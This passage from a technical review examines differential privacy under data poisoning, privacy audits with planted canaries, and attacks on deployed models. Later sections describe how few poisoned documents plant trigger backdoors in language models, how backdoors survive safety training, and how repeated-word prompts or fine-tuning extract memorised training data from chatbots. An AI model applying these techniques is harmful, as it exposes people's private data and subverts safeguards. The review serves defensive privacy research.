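Training is partly random, so running a training algorithm *A* on a dataset *D* can produce many different models, each with some probability. The algorithm is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one record, and for every set *S* of possible models,

Pr[*A*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*A*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ.

If ε and δ were both zero, the record would have no effect on the model. δ is a small allowance for failure, which developers normally set far below one divided by the number of records.

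The guarantee still holds under poisoning because it covers every pair of datasets that differ in one record. Suppose an attacker adds a set of examples *P* to a hospital's data. The hospital then trains on *P* and its own records, which may or may not include the target. The two possible datasets differ only in that record, so the inequality applies to them, whatever examples *P* contains and however many there are. This argument requires only that the attacker choose *P* without knowing whether the target is in the data, which is what they want to find out.

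Older definitions of privacy, such as k-anonymity, depended on the data. K-anonymity treats a record as private if at least *k* records are similar, but poisoning can make such a record stand out anyway. Nasr, Song and colleagues (2021) point out in *Adversary Instantiation* that differential privacy must hold even for pathologically constructed datasets. Differential privacy is also immune to post-processing, so its limit on leakage holds whether an attacker queries the finished model, reads its weights or compares it with a thousand shadow models.

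### What an attacker can still achieve

The limit on membership inference follows directly from the definition. Let *S* be the set of models for which the attacker answers "member". The probability of ending up in *S* is the true-positive rate (TPR) if the target is in the data and the false-positive rate (FPR) if it isn't, so

TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ.

Applying the definition in the other direction, to the models for which the attacker answers "non-member", gives a mirror inequality:

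1 − FPR ≤ e^ε × (1 − TPR) + δ.

The table shows what the two inequalities allow when δ is close to zero. The last column gives the highest share of accusations that could be correct at any threshold if one candidate in 1,000 is a member, as in the earlier example.

| ε | Highest true-positive rate at 0.1% false positives | Highest precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 0.27% |
| 2 | 0.74% | 0.73% |
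| 4 | 5.5% | 5.2% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 75% |

At ε = 8 and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the first inequality bounds the true-positive rate at 298%, which is no limit, and the mirror inequality lowers the bound only to 99.97%. *Truth Serum* reports that eight mislabelled copies of a photograph let the attacker find 59% of members at the same false-positive rate. That is possible only if e^ε is at least 590, which means ε is at least 6.4. Training with ε = 4 would have limited the attacker to 5.5% of members, regardless of the number of copies.

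Similar arguments cover the other attacks. In attribute inference, the attacker has to distinguish two versions of a record. If "differing in one record" means adding or removing one, changing one version to the other takes two steps, so the factor becomes e^(2ε). Some papers count a replacement as a single step, so ε = 4 in one paper can correspond to as much as 8 in another.

To bound extraction, suppose a secret has *N* equally likely values. An attacker with a model trained without the secret guesses it with probability 1/*N*, so an attacker with a model trained with it succeeds with probability at most e^ε/*N* + δ. For a six-digit code and ε = 8, that is about 0.3%. A random secret that appears once is therefore fairly safe even at an ε that barely restricts membership inference.

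### Training with noise

The usual way to train a neural network with this guarantee is DP-SGD, a modified form of ordinary gradient descent. It repeats four steps:

1. Pick a random batch, including each training example with a small probability *q*.
2. Compute the gradient for each example separately, and shorten any gradient longer than a fixed length *C* to exactly *C*.
3. Add up the gradients, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ*C* to every coordinate, and divide by the expected batch size.
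4. Update the model.

The second step, gradient clipping, limits how far one record can push the model, much like the loss clipping described earlier. Clipping alone guarantees nothing, since an attacker may still detect a small push, so noise is added to hide it. The noise is only sufficient with clipping, because without a limit some record could always have a gradient large enough to be detected.

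A developer finds ε for a whole training run by adding up the leakage from thousands of steps. Nasr and colleagues note that simple addition gives values above 10,000 for accurate networks. A better accounting method, published in 2016, gave proven values below 10 for the same algorithm. The ε a developer reports is therefore the lowest upper limit anyone has proved, and the true leakage could be lower.

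Differential privacy can greatly reduce a model's accuracy. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) cites results for CIFAR-10 in which the best model with ε of about 1 was 60% accurate, compared with over 99% for the best models without privacy. Accuracy above 80% required an ε of about 8. Developers therefore have a strong reason to choose values of ε so high that the proved limit guarantees little, and to hope that real attacks fall well short of that limit.

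### Repeated secrets and facts about populations

The basic guarantee covers one record. If a secret appears in *k* records, a result called group privacy replaces e^ε with e^*k*ε and multiplies δ by

(e^*k*ε − 1) / (e^ε − 1).

Suppose a patient's details appear ten times, as the invented personal details did in one of the earlier experiments with tampered models. With ε = 1, the factor rises from 2.7 to about 22,000. A δ of 0.00001 grows to about 0.13, which makes the allowance for failure a serious risk too. Only copies of the patient's own details count towards *k*. Adding more poison doesn't weaken the guarantee, because the poison is in the data whether or not the patient's details are.

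A developer can avoid part of this problem by treating everything one person contributes as a single record. That doesn't help if other people's emails also mention the secret.

Differential privacy also doesn't hide what a model learns from people in general, which an attacker can apply to anyone. It doesn't hide statistics of the training set either. Two datasets in which 30% and 50% of the people are women differ in a fifth of their records, and group privacy gives no useful limit for that many records. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover attacks that poison data to learn such statistics.

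The guarantee has two more limits that matter to anyone who relies on suppliers. Fine-tuning a model with DP-SGD protects the fine-tuning data but not the data someone else used for pre-training. The guarantee also assumes that the training program actually clips gradients and adds noise, and malicious training code could skip both steps.

### Measuring leakage with planted records

An audit turns the inequality round. If an attack achieves certain error rates, then

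ε ≥ ln[(TPR − δ) / FPR],

so a successful attack proves that ε can't be below some value. Auditors use this to catch programming errors, where the measured value exceeds the proved one, and to find out how pessimistic the proofs are.

Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020), in *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, used poisoned examples as the records to detect. They trained 500 models on a clean dataset and 500 on a version in which up to eight copies of a poisoned example replaced ordinary records, then tested how well they could tell the two groups of models apart. They divided the resulting lower bound on ε by the number of copies, following group privacy. Because they also allowed for chance, even a perfect attack with 500 models in each group could show, at 99% confidence, only that ε is at least 4.54.

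Jagielski and colleagues first tested a standard backdoor, a white square in the corner of a picture. With clipping, it gave a lower bound on ε of at most 0.11, even when they added no noise and the true ε was infinite. Such backdoors rely on long gradients, which clipping shortens. The researchers therefore designed a poisoned example that points in the direction in which the ordinary data varies least, so that its effect is easy to detect even after clipping. On pictures of clothing with a proved ε of 4, this raised the lower bound to as much as 0.89.

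That figure came from models that all started from the same weights. When each model started from ordinary random weights, the best figure was 0.54. At a proved ε of 16, the figures were 2.43 with the same starting weights and 0.72 with random ones. The standard proofs hold for any starting weights, so randomising them doesn't lower the proved ε, though it seems to improve privacy.

Nasr and colleagues then trained models on handwritten digits with a proved ε of 2 and compared attackers ranging from one who only queries the final model to one who inserts gradients directly and watches every update. The measured leakage matched the proved limit for the strongest attacker, so no proof can give a tighter limit without assuming a weaker attacker. The leakage was far lower for the most realistic attacker. Watching every update gave surprisingly little advantage over seeing only the final model.

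For a few years this supported the view that a large ε was safe in practice. Nasr and colleagues mention an argument that language models trained with ε = 100,000 might be safe, although the formula gives no useful guarantee at that value. Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024) weakened that view in *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, where they audited models trained from the worst starting weights they could devise. They queried only the final model. With a proved ε of 10 and 1,000 training records, they measured an ε of 7.21 for handwritten digits and 6.95 for CIFAR-10. With the full datasets, they measured 6.48 and 4.96.

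### Cheaper audits, and audits of language models

Training hundreds of models is impractical for large systems, so newer audits use a single training run. They include or omit each of many canaries at random, then guess which ones the model trained on. The results depend heavily on the canaries, so a low measured ε may only mean that the auditor chose poor ones. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) reports that an audit using random images as canaries measured an ε of only 0.15 for an image classifier with a proved ε of 8, or 0.48 if the model had first trained on public data. Canaries optimised for auditing, combined with a better statistical procedure, gave values several times higher than those in earlier work.

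Another weakness is that these audits usually reduce the evidence to a list of guesses. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) instead adds up what the auditor observes about the canaries throughout training and models the total as a bell curve. This gave clearly better estimates in its experiments, but outsiders can't use the method because the auditor has to observe the training.

For language models, the choice of canary text matters too. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) describes an audit that replaces some of the Enron emails with canaries before fine-tuning a model, with or without differential privacy. Some canaries are generated passages that are moderately hard to predict, with a perplexity of about 28 to 110, a range that had worked well in earlier experiments. Others are pairs of tokens that never appear side by side in the ordinary data. The auditor can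 repeat each canary several times, but the result then applies to a repeated secret, so the auditor must account for group privacy before comparing it with the ε for a single record.

Two models with the same proved ε can leak different amounts. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025), a review of the field, cites work that found significant differences in leakage depending on settings such as the learning rate or batch size. A developer who wants to know how much a particular model leaks therefore needs both the proof and an audit.

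Modi and colleagues report that by 2026, audits in a broad range of settings measured values within about 30% of the proved ε, including settings where the attacker plants an ordinary input and sees only the final model. The gap between measured and proved ε, which had made large values of ε seem safe, has therefore mostly closed for the worst cases that auditors can construct.

### The auditor's record and other people's records

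These audits use poisoning, but most aren't active inference attacks, because the auditor only tries to detect the planted example. A high audit result shows that the training method can leak some record in some dataset, but not that an outsider could expose a typical patient.

Even so, Tramèr and colleagues' warning about privacy tests on typical records also applies to audits with typical canaries. For the hardest photographs in *Truth Serum*, the passive attack had a true-positive rate of 0.1% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, from which an auditor would calculate a lower bound on ε of zero. With four mislabelled copies, the true-positive rate rose to 43%, which raises the bound to ln(430), or about 6.1, for the same photographs and training method. If outsiders can add data, an audit with worst-case canaries is therefore the better guide to most people's risk.

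Modi and colleagues propose a defence that scores each example during DP-SGD training and removes the ones that look most like outliers. An example's score can depend on the other examples only through the privately trained model, and they prove that this filtering doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee. In their tests on existing canaries that an attacker can plant as ordinary inputs, filtering reduced the measured leakage, sometimes to almost zero, with little loss of accuracy.

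Modi and colleagues caution that this may reflect a weakness in current audits, since the filter removes exactly the kind of example that auditors plant. In an active inference attack, the filter might remove the mislabelled copies, which would restore the target's protection, or the target itself, which now looks like the exception. Either would thwart the attacker, but the filter achieves nothing if the copies are numerous enough to look normal and the target survives. The filter may also discard records from people who really are unusual. Modi and colleagues found this effect mild when minority groups were large or the filter removed few records.

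### Tampered starting weights

Annamalai and De Cristofaro chose bad starting weights to test a privacy proof. A malicious supplier of pre-trained models could give a customer weights chosen the same way. Feng and Tramèr showed that the previous section's trap for a single known record brings actual leakage under DP-SGD close to the proved limit.

The proof for DP-SGD covers a worst case in which the target's whole gradient always lands on the same weights, no other record affects those weights, and the attacker sees every step. Feng and Tramèr's supplier arranges the first two conditions. The customer freezes most of the model and trains only the last layer or layers. The supplier sets the frozen part so that one unit responds very strongly to the target and not at all to any other record. After clipping, nearly all of the target's gradient falls on weights connected to that unit. After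 fine-tuning, the supplier queries the model on the target and compares its answer with the one it gave before fine-tuning.

In one of their set-ups, the customer made 27 passes over CIFAR-10 in 2,700 steps, with *C* and σ both set to 1. The target appeared in about 27 batches and moved the chosen weights by about 27 units in total. The accumulated noise had a standard deviation of √2,700, or about 52 units. The proved upper bound on ε was 3, and the attack gave a lower bound of about 2.2. Across all their set-ups, the lower bound was between 64% and 73% of the upper bound.

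Feng and Tramèr computed these figures from the two bell curves, without training hundreds of models. The calculation assumes that the customer keeps most layers frozen and that the model keeps giving the target the same wrong label throughout fine-tuning. The supplier can ensure the second condition only by controlling the final layer's starting weights. The fine-tuned models had accuracies of only 36% to 52%.

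The limit held, even though leakage came close to it. A shift of 27 units against noise of 52 would let the supplier find only about 0.5% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. With the settings that gave a proved ε of 8, the same calculation puts the share found at about 3%, far below the 99.97% that the general formula allows. The attack comes close to the proved ε only at much lower false-positive rates, where the supplier finds almost no members. So Gaussian noise can protect people better at ordinary error rates than ε alone suggests, at least against an attacker who sees only the final model.

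Feng and Tramèr conclude that developers who accept a large ε because they believe real leakage is much lower are unsafe if they don't trust the source of their starting model. They seem right that these developers can't rely on the gap between the proven limit on leakage and the leakage they expect. A developer who chose a small ε loses little protection, because the proof holds even if someone tampered with the starting weights.

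### Poisoned data against DP-SGD

Chameleon, which adapts the number of mislabelled copies to attack models that return only labels, did badly against DP-SGD. Chaudhari and colleagues trained models on CIFAR-10 at seven levels of ε, five of which appear here.

| ε | Model accuracy | Members found at 1% false positives | At 10% false positives | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 84.3% | 22.6% | 42.9% | 0.768 |
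| 100 | 57.6% | 6.1% | 26.7% | 0.618 |
| 16 | 56.4% | 0% | 14.2% | 0.558 |
| 8 | 54.8% | 0% | 12.6% | 0.537 |
| 4 | 49.4% | 0% | 11.1% | 0.524 |

The zeros slightly exaggerate the success, since a blind guesser would find 1% of members at that setting. The attack's score is a count of correct labels, so probably more than 1% of non-members had the highest possible score, and any threshold that flagged a member would flag all of them too. The last two columns are more informative, and at ε = 4 they are close to the 10% and 0.5 that guessing would achieve.

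The protection at ε = 100 can't come from the proved guarantee, because it allows almost any leakage at that level. Clipping and a little noise happened to weaken this attack, but they might not weaken one designed with clipping in mind, as Jagielski and colleagues' poisoned example was.

Most of the drop in accuracy from 84.3% to 49.4% occurs between training without differential privacy and training at ε = 100. Going from 100 to 8 lowers accuracy by less than three more percentage points. Chaudhari and colleagues also changed the network's normalisation and stopped training on flipped and shifted pictures when they switched to DP-SGD, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the noise. Modi and colleagues cite results with over 80% accuracy at an ε of about 8, which suggest that a developer could do much better with careful tuning.

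As earlier sections mentioned, differential privacy also worked against Chen and colleagues' attack on a whole class and Zhang and colleagues' tampered language models.

### The claim that Loss Landscape Poisoning evades DP-SGD

Only Al Mamun and colleagues, whose attack surrounds a secret with decoys, report a way past DP-SGD. DP-SGD stopped the poisoned model from writing out the secret at every noise level they tried. They then introduced a second way to recover it, in which the attacker lists candidate numbers and gets the model's loss on each one and on versions with slightly different digits. The attacker's best guess is the candidate whose loss rises by the largest proportion when the digits change.

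Al Mamun and colleagues' results for poisoned models don't support their claim that this succeeds "at privacy budgets that preserve usable model accuracy". The fourth column shows how many standard deviations the secret's score was above or below the average for the other candidates.

| Noise (σ) | ε | Loss on new text | Secret's score | Secret's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.41 | 10 | 4.81 | −0.67 | Top 100 |
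| 0.25 | 100 | 4.01 | −0.59 | Top 100 |
| 0.16 | 500 | 3.76 | 0.22 | Top 50 |
| 0.01 | Infinite | 3.20 | 1.37 | Top 5 |
| 0.001 | Infinite | 1.90 | 2.92 | First |
| 0.0001 | Infinite | 0.71 | 17.62 | First |

The secret ranks first only where ε is infinite, which means there is no privacy guarantee. In the last row, where the model is still good, the noise is one ten-thousandth of the clipping length, so training with DP-SGD did not provide any useful differential privacy.

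At ε = 10, the secret's score was below average. If the other scores roughly follow a bell curve, about three quarters of the candidates ranked above it. The secret could then be in the top 100 only if the list had no more than about 130 candidates, and with a list that short, a random guess would do as well. Even if the scores were distributed very differently, the list couldn't have had more than about 320 candidates. Al Mamun and colleagues report that the secret never reached the top 100 in models without poison, which is hard to reconcile with such a short list, but they give no scores for those models.

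The model at ε = 10 also performed poorly. Its loss of 4.81 means it was about as uncertain of the next token as if it were choosing among 120 equally likely ones, compared with two for the model in the last row. This supports the paper's point that strong noise degrades performance, at least for a small model with these settings, but getting an unusable model is not evidence that the attack works.

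Al Mamun and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for their claim, arguing mistakenly that differential privacy limits a record's influence on the model's parameters but not on the shape of the loss around the secret. The attacker calculates that shape from the model, so the guarantee covers it too, because differential privacy is immune to post-processing. The decoys can shape the loss however the attacker likes, because they are in the data either way, but ε limits how much the real number can change it. For a random nine-digit number that appears once, ε = 10 allows at most a 0.002% chance, plus δ, of ranking first among all billion possibilities. With a shortlist of 130 that already contains the secret, the guarantee sets no useful limit, so even ranking first wouldn't contradict it.

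The test used one secret and one model, GPT-2 Small, so it can't establish a success rate. With weak noise (σ = 0.001), the model never wrote out the secret, but the secret still ranked first by loss. A developer who only checks whether a model repeats secrets could therefore wrongly conclude that such weak noise had made it safe.

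## What deployed systems show about the risk

To attack a deployed system, someone has to add data to its training set and later query the trained model. Researchers have tried each step on real datasets and commercial models, but in separate studies, and most of the poisoning studies were not about privacy.

### Poisoning web-scale datasets

Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, so anyone who wants the pictures has to download them from the original sites. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that the domain names of some of these sites have expired. An attacker can buy an expired domain name and serve different pictures from it, while the captions in the list stay the same. At 2023 prices, an attacker could control at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, about 40,000 pictures, for $60 a year.

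Even new datasets had this weakness. Collecting COYO-700M took nearly a year, and on the day of its release in August 2022, $1,000 would have bought the domains behind 0.1% of its pictures. To check that people still downloaded such datasets, Carlini and colleagues bought six domains from each of ten datasets and logged the requests. They counted over 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. (They served no pictures at all.)

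The attacker can't change the captions, but this hardly matters for an active inference attack. Someone who wants a mislabelled copy of a photograph can buy a domain hosting a picture that already has the wrong caption, then replace that picture with the photograph. Carlini and colleagues simulated something similar by replacing 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of the total, in their own copy of LAION-400M. The trained model misclassified the chosen picture in 60% of their attempts. They didn't test whether the model also revealed more about its training data.

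Their other attack targets the Wikipedia snapshots that developers train on. Wikipedia makes these snapshots on fixed dates by copying the articles in order, so an attacker can predict, usually to within about half an hour, when an article will be copied and edit it just beforehand. Editors may soon undo the change, but it remains in the snapshot. From past edits, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get changes into 6.5% of English Wikipedia. They made no edits themselves, and they expect that bans and limits on editing would keep a real attacker well below that figure.

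Six of the datasets now come with checksums for their pictures, and the most popular download program can reject any picture that doesn't match. But the check also rejects pictures with harmless changes, such as resizing. Of 3.3 million pictures in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their checksums. So developers who want as much data as possible have a reason to leave the check off. Three datasets that came out after the first version of the paper had no checksums.

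### How much poison a large model needs

In a dataset of a trillion tokens, 0.01% is 100 million tokens and 0.1% is a billion. If attackers always needed to control a fixed share, larger training sets would be harder to poison.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their share of the training text. They trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, and gave larger models proportionally more text. The poisoned documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough, but 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

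The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. Teaching Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger took nearly the same number of poisoned examples even as the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service gave similar results.

Commercial chatbots go through further training after they learn from web text, which might remove the poison. Souly and colleagues state that they haven't shown an attack that survives it. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, had tested whether attacks survive in models with up to 7 billion parameters. They poisoned 0.1% of the web text, then trained the models in the usual way to be helpful and harmless chatbots. Three of four attacks still had a measurable effect, making the models produce gibberish on cue, repeat their prompts on cue,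 or favour a product or false claim that the attacker had chosen. The fourth, which tried to make the models obey harmful requests, failed. The gibberish attack survived even when only 0.001% of the text was poisoned.

The attack that makes a model repeat its prompt comes closest to a privacy attack. It could expose the confidential instructions a company gave its chatbot, or a document that a user has pasted in, but it reveals nothing from the training data.

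These results show that an outsider could plausibly plant some behaviour in a large model. They are weaker evidence about active inference attacks, because a trigger phrase appears nowhere else in the training data, so clean text never teaches the model to respond to it differently. An active inference attack also requires the victim's record to change the model noticeably. A record that appears once among billions might not do so, however well the model has learned the poison. Furukawa and Oprea's attack on pooled fine-tuning data remained effective as the clean data grew, but they tested it on no more than 10,000 examples.

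### Public text and private records

Outsiders can most easily poison datasets built from public data, where most of the other records are public too. Learning that a developer trained on somebody's blog post seldom harms the blogger. The records that people most want to protect are in hospitals, banks and company archives, where outsiders usually can't add data.

Panda and colleagues' phishing attack is designed to get around this by poisoning web text so that the model later leaks secrets from a company's fine-tuning data. Its weak point is that the poison has to survive a long stretch of clean training before the fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues' results make it more plausible that poison could last that long, but Souly and colleagues found that continued clean training slowly weakened one of their backdoors, the one that made a model switch from English to German.

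Some attackers could get closer to the private data. Souly and colleagues note that developers often hire outside contractors to write fine-tuning examples, and that an attacker might infiltrate this group. They add that researchers have studied the feasibility of this less than that of poisoning the web.

Depending on the provider's terms, a chatbot's users may also be able to add training data by talking to it, as Furukawa and Oprea's weaker attacker does. This attack is impossible if the provider never trains on conversations. If users can opt out, doing so protects their own conversations, because an attacker can't extract text that the model never trained on. It doesn't protect people who stay in, since an attacker won't opt out either and can still add training data.

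### Reading from commercial models

In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*, Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025) prompted GPT-3.5 Turbo, then the model behind ChatGPT, with random snippets of Wikipedia. Only 0.02% of the tokens it produced belonged to passages copied from known web text. A similar OpenAI model without the chatbot training copied about 40 times as much. This suggested that the chatbot had memorised plenty of text but had learned not to reproduce it.

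They found two ways to undo that training. One, used in late 2023, was to ask the model to repeat a word such as "poem" forever. After a few hundred repetitions, it often began producing other text, some of it from its training data. For $200, they collected 27,171 different passages of at least 50 tokens, though their introduction says only "more than 10,000". By an automated count, 9.5% of the outputs they checked contained phone numbers or email addresses. This method barely worked on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which produced text from 23 documents for $113, and it didn't work on GPT-4. OpenAI has since blocked it.

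In the other method, Nasr and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train the models on 1,000 passages, so that the models would continue a text instead of answering it. This cost $3 for GPT-3.5 and $30 for GPT-4. Afterwards, 24% of GPT-3.5's outputs and 20% of GPT-4's contained memorised text that was not among the 1,000 passages, compared with 1% or less before. The attacker could also target particular documents. When given the beginning of an excerpt from a published book, GPT-3.5 reproduced at least the next 50 tokens exactly in about 4% of cases.

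All of these models are obsolete by late 2026, and newer ones may leak more or less. We also learn little about private data from these experiments, because Nasr and colleagues could confirm a leak only by finding the same passage in a nine-terabyte collection of public text. They would have missed anything OpenAI had obtained privately. They did show that a chatbot's refusal to recite its training data isn't evidence that the data is gone.

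*Sleeping Secrets* (Li, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) makes a similar point about smaller models. The models tested had learned people's email addresses and then partly lost the ability to recall them during further training. The attacker asks the model to guess addresses, keeps the guesses to which the model assigns the highest probability, and fine-tunes the model on them. Across six models, this raised the share of real addresses the attacker could recover by 6 to 21 percentage points. In one comparison, recovery rose from 42% to 63% for a model that had been trained on the addresses, but did not improve for one that had not been trained on them. The attack did much worse when the link between a person and the secret was random, as it is for a card number.

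Neither fine-tuning attack is an active inference attack, because the attacker changes the model only after it has learned the private data. But a poisoner could presumably also fine-tune the model if the provider allows it.

### What an interface rules out

The kind of answer a model returns limits which active inference attacks are possible. The table gives the least that each attack needs.

| What the model returns | Active inference attacks that can use it |
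|---|---|
| Only a label | Chameleon's membership inference, and Chase and colleagues' inference of dataset statistics |
| Confidence in each label | Tramèr and colleagues' membership and attribute inference |
| Generated text | Panda and colleagues' phishing, Al Mamun and colleagues' decoys, and Furukawa and Oprea's recovery of questions |
| The probability of any text the attacker supplies | Tramèr and colleagues' ranking of possible secret codes |

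An attacker can't use probabilities to rank possible secret codes if a chatbot returns only text. That ranking is the most carefully measured attack on language models, but the others are still possible. Withholding probabilities also makes membership inference much harder, because the strongest tests need the model's loss on the exact text being tested.

### Membership inference on large language models

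Even with access to a model's losses, passive membership inference works poorly on normally trained language models. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained over 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters to test LiRA, the likelihood-ratio attack, using 128 shadow models per attack. When the victim's model had trained on its data once, with about 20 tokens of text per parameter, the AUC was always below 0.7. For the largest model it was 0.553, little better than guessing.

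Repeating training data made the attack more effective. Its AUC was 0.744 against a small model that made two passes over half of the data, compared with 0.620 against one that made a single pass over all of it. Against another model, trained for ten passes, it reached 0.797. Examples from late in training were also easier to identify than early ones. Both findings suggest that a company's fine-tuning data, which comes last in training and is often repeated, is more exposed than the web text used earlier.

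The attack was also unreliable on individual examples. Whether it identified one correctly often depended on the random order of the training data and on which model it attacked. Jebreel and colleagues found similar instability in image classifiers, mostly among the highest scores. They conclude that LiRA is better for ranking records in an audit than for picking out a few members from one model, as an attacker would want to.

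Hayes and colleagues also tested whether the examples most vulnerable to membership inference were easy to extract. Of the 1,000 examples that LiRA rated most likely to be in one model's training set, 713 were members. But an attacker would have needed about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of generating even the easiest of these. An attacker may therefore be able to tell that a model was trained on a record even if the model never outputs it.

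An outsider could hardly afford to repeat this attack on a commercial model, because it would require training dozens of similar "shadow" models. Poisoning weakens this usually good argument that large language models are safe from membership inference. In Tramèr and colleagues' experiments, attackers who poisoned the training data needed fewer shadow models, and poisoning helped most with the ordinary records that passive attacks missed.

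Hayes and colleagues didn't poison any data, so a low AUC for passive attacks shouldn't reassure a developer who lets strangers contribute data. But nobody has shown that poisoning would raise the AUC by much at the scale Hayes and colleagues tested, which was over 20 billion training tokens. The text models that Tramèr and colleagues poisoned were trained on about three million.

### Looking for real attacks

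Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they knew of no real attack that had poisoned a web-scale dataset. They searched two datasets for signs that someone had bought expired domains for this purpose and replaced the pictures. In Conceptual Captions, for which they had the original pictures, they found one domain with a new owner and different pictures. It belonged to a speculator who was showing advertisements. In LAION-400M, they examined a few thousand of the domains with altered pictures, and none looked malicious.

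This is modest evidence that attackers weren't using that particular method by 2022. The search couldn't have detected poison from a site's original owner, a contractor or someone chatting with a model. It also looked for poisoning in general, so finding some wouldn't have shown that the attacker wanted to learn about the training data.

An active inference attack would be especially easy to miss because it doesn't have to cause errors that users would notice. Attackers can take down the poisoned page once a crawler has copied it, and their later queries may look like anyone else's.

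Even if a leak is noticed, investigators might not trace it to poisoned data. If a chatbot prints a stranger's phone number, most people will assume that it memorised the number without any poisoning, as GPT-3.5 seems to have done. To show that poisoning caused the leak, the developer would have to find perhaps a few dozen odd sentences in the training data, then train another model without them to see whether the leak disappeared. Few developers are likely to do that over one phone number. An absence of recorded incidents would therefore be weak evidence that quiet, targeted attacks don't happen. It would be stronger evidence against large attacks, since a thief who used thousands of stolen card numbers would probably attract attention.

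Another reason to expect few attacks so far is that personal data is often easier to get by stealing a database or sending a fraudulent email. Poisoning a model is slow, the attacker can't be sure that a developer will use the data, and the result may be one number that is right one time in ten. This argument is weakest where the attacker already contributes data, as in a joint project between rival companies, because adding poison then takes almost no extra effort.

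### Official taxonomies and guidance

Official taxonomies give developers little reason to consider poisoning and privacy attacks together. The 2023 edition of the taxonomy from NIST, the US standards institute, covers them in separate sections. It divides poisoning into types such as targeted and backdoor attacks, and privacy attacks into types such as data reconstruction, membership inference and property inference. The 2025 edition, by Vassilev and colleagues, also treats them separately.

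Recent surveys follow a similar pattern. Li and colleagues' survey of fine-tuning security lists the main aims of attackers, such as staying hidden and weakening a model's refusals. The list doesn't include learning other people's training data, although the survey briefly mentions poisoned models that target privacy. Oualha (2025), in *SoK: Privacy-Enhancing Technologies in Artificial Intelligence*, counts both data poisoning and membership inference as active attacks on privacy but describes them separately.

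One of the privacy measures in Oualha's survey illustrates the danger of treating poisoning and privacy separately. To make a model forget a sensitive record, a developer can add copies of it with random wrong labels and train the model further. Tramèr and colleagues also used mislabelled copies, but to expose a record. The developer's copies may well be harmless, because the model sees them after the original instead of alongside it, and because copies with different wrong labels worked poorly as poison. But a developer who knew about active inference attacks would at least test for membership leaks afterwards.

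European regulators start by assessing the finished model. In its opinion on AI models, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, said that a model trained on personal data isn't always anonymous and that authorities should judge each claim of anonymity case by case (EDPB, 2024). Whether a model is anonymous matters because EU data protection law applies only to personal data. According to slides by the board's secretariat, a model can count as anonymous if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract the personal data used to create it, either directly or through queries (EDPB, 2025).

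That standard seems to cover leaks caused by poisoning, since it concerns what people can get out of the model, however the leak arose. But testing could miss these leaks. The slides list attacks that a model should resist, including membership inference, attribute inference and the reconstruction of training data, but not poisoning. A developer could run all of these tests on a random sample of records, find almost nothing, and miss the one patient whose record an attacker had surrounded with mislabelled copies. The slides also mention the choice of data sources as evidence of anonymity, so an authority could ask who was able to add data and whether the developer had tested how much a poisoner could expose.
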